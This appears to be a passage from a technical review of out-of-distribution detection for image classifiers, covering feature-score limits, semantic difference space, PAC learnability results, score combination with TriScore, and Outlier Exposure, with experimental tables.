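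Some researchers try to avoid this confusion by measuring uncertainty about the model's weights, for example by checking how much several separately trained networks disagree. But this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, while the number of possible OOD inputs stays the same. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks in this way, adding ID data made its OOD detection worse, until it was close to that of a single ordinary network.

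### Information that is missing and information nobody can find

A feature score can fail because the features contain nothing that separates a new class from the known ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. In a plot of the two main directions, the dogs' features almost completely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network can rely on fur, legs and ears, which dogs also have, to tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs.

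The features may also contain the necessary information in a form that nobody can identify without OOD examples. To estimate how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates ID and OOD features with a flat boundary. Unlike a real detector, the probe learned from labelled examples of both groups. They tested it on other examples from the same datasets and treated its AUROC as a ceiling for any feature score. On ImageNet-OOD, the probe's AUROC was more than five points below perfect, even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet images.

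The probe's AUROC is only an approximate ceiling. If OOD features surround a cluster of ID features on all sides, no flat boundary can separate the two, but distance from the cluster's center can. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is therefore too strong.

Next, they measured how much the Mahalanobis score loses by including irrelevant directions. They found the main directions of the combined ID and OOD features and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised the score's AUROC by more than ten points on average across two ResNets and two vision transformers. On the transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between the score and the probe.

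A deployed detector can't use OOD inputs to choose its directions, and directions chosen for one kind of OOD input don't suit another. On a small vision transformer, 32 directions chosen with the help of ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it worse on textures and on plants and animals. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are also meant to reduce the influence of unhelpful directions, using only ID data. On the transformers, they did little better than the plain Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet-OOD, and sometimes worse.

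Even perfect knowledge of the ID distribution wouldn't settle which score is best. Li and colleagues give an example with a single feature, which follows a Gaussian with mean 0 for ID inputs and mean 2 for OOD inputs, with a variance of 1 in both cases. There are two natural ways to score an input:

| Score | AUROC if the OOD mean is 2 | AUROC if the OOD mean is −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ID density (higher near 0) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
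| Lower values count as more familiar | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The best possible score ranks inputs by the ratio p(x | ID) / p(x | OOD), but ID data provide only the numerator. The second score is the best one if the OOD mean is 2 but performs very badly if it is −2, and the user cannot determine which case applies from any amount of ID data. Ranking by density is a cautious choice that works moderately well in both cases.

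### What the class labels teach a network to notice

The cats and dogs suggest that a classifier's labels determine which differences it can detect. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, make this precise for a linear classifier whose classes have means μ_1 to μ_k and the same Gaussian spread. They define the semantic difference space as all the directions that can be built from differences between class means:

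S = span{μ_1 − μ_2, …, μ_{k−1} − μ_k}

The differences between the means of k known classes span at most k − 1 dimensions, so a classifier for cats, dogs and horses has at most two. All the classes have the same mean in every other direction, so those directions don't help with classification, and weight decay gradually reduces their weights to zero. If a new class's mean differs from a known class's mean only in those directions, the classifier's outputs for the two classes follow the same distribution, and a logit score can't separate them, however far apart their means are.

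The proof relies on some simplifying assumptions about training, and Long and colleagues describe their extension to nonlinear networks as conceptual. The proof also concerns only the outputs. A deep network's features may still contain differences that do not affect its outputs, which is why ViM can detect inputs that the energy score misses.

Their experiment with dog breeds tests the idea on real networks. They trained one ResNet-50 with 100 dog breeds merged into a single class, alongside 99 other classes, and another with the 100 breeds as separate classes. The table shows the range of AUROC, in percent, over ten post-hoc scores.

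| Training classes | 26 new dog breeds | 20 new classes other than dogs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One dog class and 99 others | 50.1–52.6 | 61.5–81.1 |
| 100 separate breeds | 58.9–76.3 | 93.5–98.0 |

Both networks learned from pictures of the same 100 breeds, but only the one with separate breed labels could detect new breeds. The last column doesn't compare the networks fairly, because the first network also had to tell the new objects from 99 known classes of objects and animals.

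Even when all ten scores give results near 50%, the features might still contain information about breeds that the scores don't capture. Long and colleagues therefore also train a linear probe on half of an OOD dataset and an equal number of ID pictures, then measure its AUROC, which they call OOD separability. The next table compares OOD separability with the best of the ten scores on an ImageNet-1K ResNet-50.

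| Test set | Contents | Probe | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSB-hard | New classes (near) | 96.8 | 77.2 |
| NINCO | New classes (near) | 93.6 | 85.2 |
| iNaturalist | New classes (far) | 99.8 | 97.9 |
| Textures | New classes (far) | 99.3 | 97.5 |
| ImageNet-C | Trained classes, corrupted pictures | 98.7 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Trained classes, newly collected pictures | 66.5 | 58.9 |

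On SSB-hard, the probe beats the best detector by almost 20 points. Long and colleagues conclude that current detectors fail to use a difference that the features contain, so this kind of near-OOD input deserves more research.

The gap probably overstates how much a detector without outlier data could improve. The probe separates ImageNet-C just as well, even though those pictures show trained classes, so a high value doesn't mean that the features identify new classes as new. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many SSB-hard pictures also show trained classes. A detector that treats those pictures as familiar therefore can't exceed an AUROC of about 79%, and the best score is already close to that. The probe can exceed this limit because it learns what this particular dataset looks like.

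Lee and Kang's linear detector, also fitted to OOD features, likewise lost seven points of AUROC on ImageNet when tested on an unseen OOD dataset. A probe measures how well someone could detect inputs after seeing labelled examples of them.

### What learning theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied the limits of detection with PAC learning, a theory of when a limited number of examples is enough to learn a rule that is probably approximately correct. The learner sees only ID examples and must produce a rule that accepts or flags each new input. It knows a family of possible situations, each consisting of an ID distribution and an OOD distribution, but not which one it is in. If a share α of future inputs is OOD, the rule's error is

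(1 − α) · (share of ID inputs flagged) + α · (share of OOD inputs accepted)

Detection is learnable if the learner can get close to the lowest possible error in every situation in the family.

If the ID and OOD distributions overlap, no rule can be perfect, because the same input could come from either. Fang and colleagues proved that assuming no overlap is not enough to make OOD detection learnable when the learner has to choose from a limited class of rules. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved the same for a learner that can use any rule and collect as many ID examples as the situation requires. However many examples it has, infinitely many situations are consistent with them, and an input that is ID in one of these situations is OOD in another.

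They also showed that no learner can guarantee an error below α(1 − α) in all these situations. If 10% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 9%. Accepting every input gives an error of 10%, so without further assumptions no detector can guarantee an improvement of more than one percentage point over having no detector.

Fang and colleagues conjectured that detection is learnable whenever a sufficiently simple class of rules contains a perfect one for each situation. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this with a class in which each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. This is about as simple as a class of rules can be, but a learner can never tell from ID examples which number is the exception.

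Their positive results need stronger assumptions:

| Assumption | Rule that works | Number of ID examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ID and OOD inputs are always more than a known distance τ apart | Accept anything within τ of a training example | Can be fixed in advance if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the OOD density has a known limit on how abruptly it changes | Accept anything within a small distance of a training example | As above |
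| No overlap, and the ID density has such a limit | Accept regions where the estimated ID density is high enough | As above |
| No overlap, and the ID data have a density and fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Accept anything inside the smallest convex region around the training examples | Depends on the unknown distribution |

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) takes a similar approach and gives conditions that are necessary and sufficient in some practical settings.

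The first rule in the table is the nearest-neighbor score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. Its guarantee depends on the space in which distance is measured. In the features of the airplane, cat and truck classifier, dogs overlap with cats, so no gap τ separates them. Cats and dogs may be further apart in raw pixel space, but the number of examples needed to cover a region can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The theorem is most useful when the representation separates new classes from known ones, and ID data alone can't confirm that a classifier's features do this.

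### Is it enough that new things look less familiar?

These theorems cover the worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks are more favorable. The familiarity hypothesis offers a possible reason. If trucks usually activate a classifier's animal features less than animals do, a detector can flag trucks without having learned truck features.

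The dog-breed experiment supports this reply. The network trained to classify 100 separate breeds had never learned to distinguish dogs from anything else, but nine of the ten scores still reached an AUROC of at least 94% on objects and other animals. Features that distinguish breeds apparently respond differently to inputs that aren't dogs.

This is a good answer to the broadest version of the criticism, Li and colleagues' claim that using such classifiers for OOD detection is "fundamentally flawed". An indirect measure can be useful if it is usually right, and on many far OOD sets it is. But the reply doesn't help with inputs that have the familiar features. For example, a donkey has most of the features of a horse, and a dog has most of the features that separate cats from airplanes.

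A developer also cannot assume that a specialized classifier will behave like the one for dog breeds. Shah's classifier for apple leaf diseases also had closely related classes, but with MSP or energy it was no better than chance at detecting cars. The number of classes may explain part of the difference. In the linear theory, a network trained on 100 classes can become sensitive to as many as 99 directions, while five classes allow at most four. The clearest failures that Li and colleagues report also come from classifiers with two or three classes. The reply is probably most reliable for classifiers with many varied classes and least reliable for those with few, like the three-animal classifier.

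Larger pretrained models reduce the problem without removing it. On ImageNet-OOD, the best of four logit scores still accepted 77% of new-class pictures with a ResNet-50 and 45% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2. The content of the pretraining set matters as well as its size. Li and colleagues found a sudden improvement on ImageNet-OOD for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but the benchmark's pictures come from that collection, so those models had already learned from the classes it treats as new.

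### Several signals from one classifier

If different scores fail on different inputs, combining them might catch more. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, tested this on adversarial shift, where an attacker slightly alters ID pictures to make the classifier mislabel them. These pictures still show trained classes, so the test measures whether a detector flags inputs that mislead the classifier, not whether it detects new classes.

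TriScore combines three signals from the frozen network:

1. An energy score, after subtracting each class's average logit on ID data.
2. An estimate of how small a change in the features would overturn the prediction.
3. A measure of how much the class probabilities change when the picture is flipped or slightly cropped.

It puts the three signals on a common scale using held-out ID images, then gives the most weight to whichever is most unusual for the current input. It needs no outliers or retraining, but it runs the network three times and computes three gradients.

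Gursoy and Mansard compared TriScore with 15 other detectors on four ImageNet networks under ten attacks. Each of the 15 had an average AUROC below 60% on at least one network. TriScore had the highest average on all four, but only between 62% and 72%. On the ResNet-50, the second of its three signals did better alone than all three combined.

TriScore ranked in the middle on ordinary OOD data. Li and colleagues likewise found that adding MSP to the Mahalanobis score helped some models on textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. Combining several signals makes a detector less dependent on any one of them, but they all come from the same network. If that network represents dogs and cats identically, every signal computed from the representation will be the same for both.

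TriScore also failed against an attacker who knew about the detector and altered inputs specifically to fool it. None of these detectors should be the only defense against someone deliberately trying to get an input accepted.

### What auxiliary outliers add

Outliers used in training can supply some of the missing information. Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on outliers, can change the features as well as the logits. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues compared Outlier Exposure with methods that use no outliers in training, on the same CIFAR networks as in Unleashing Mask. UMAP, their masked version, had the lowest FPR95 of the methods trained without outliers. "Energy training" fine-tunes the network to widen the energy gap between ID data and outliers. Each cell gives FPR95, AUROC and ID accuracy in percent.

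| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UMAP, no outliers in training | 30.71 / 93.97 / 94.01 | 72.21 / 75.57 / 74.86 |
| Outlier Exposure | 13.80 / 97.07 / 92.59 | 34.73 / 90.55 / 73.59 |
| Energy training with outliers | 18.79 / 94.58 / 80.91 | 37.90 / 88.92 / 57.85 |
| Outlier Exposure with UMAP | 12.21 / 97.48 / 94.01 | 33.62 / 91.10 / 74.76 |

Outlier Exposure more than halved the share of OOD inputs accepted on both datasets and lowered ID accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Energy training with the same outliers lowered it by 13 to 17 points. Adding UMAP to Outlier Exposure improved detection only slightly more, so training on outliers seems to provide most of the detection ability that the mask recovers.

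The outliers in this comparison were unusually helpful because they came from the ImageNet-1K training set, which contains many of the CIFAR-100 classes used as OOD inputs for the CIFAR-10 network, such as lions and tigers. Zhu and colleagues say that the set does not overlap with the ID data, but this can be true only of the individual pictures, because ImageNet-1K also contains dogs, cats and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes. The network may therefore have learned partly to recognize ImageNet pictures by their style.

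Outlier-free methods have also improved since 2023. In Hassan and colleagues' tests, DAVIS combined with DICE reached an average FPR95 of 10% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The 2023 gap is therefore no longer a reliable estimate of how much outlier data helps, although the result doesn't show that DAVIS beats Outlier Exposure, because the network and OOD sets were different.

In 2025, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without Outlier Exposure, using ImageNet pictures as outliers. Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of the six OOD sets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the ImageNet pictures.

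It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than ten points on corrupted pictures and on pictures of the same classes from other collections. Part of this loss may come from the choice of outliers, because two of the test collections also contain pictures from ImageNet. A network trained to be unsure about ImageNet pictures will probably be unsure about an ImageNet picture of a dog too. For someone who needs the classifier to keep working with a new camera or in bad weather, the lost accuracy could outweigh the gain in detection.

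A more direct approach is to add a class for everything unknown and train it on outliers. Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the unknown class, since they resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the unknown class. By the same reasoning, training the three-animal classifier on thousands of trucks as outliers would probably help it reject buses, but would do little to stop it from classifying a donkey as a horse.
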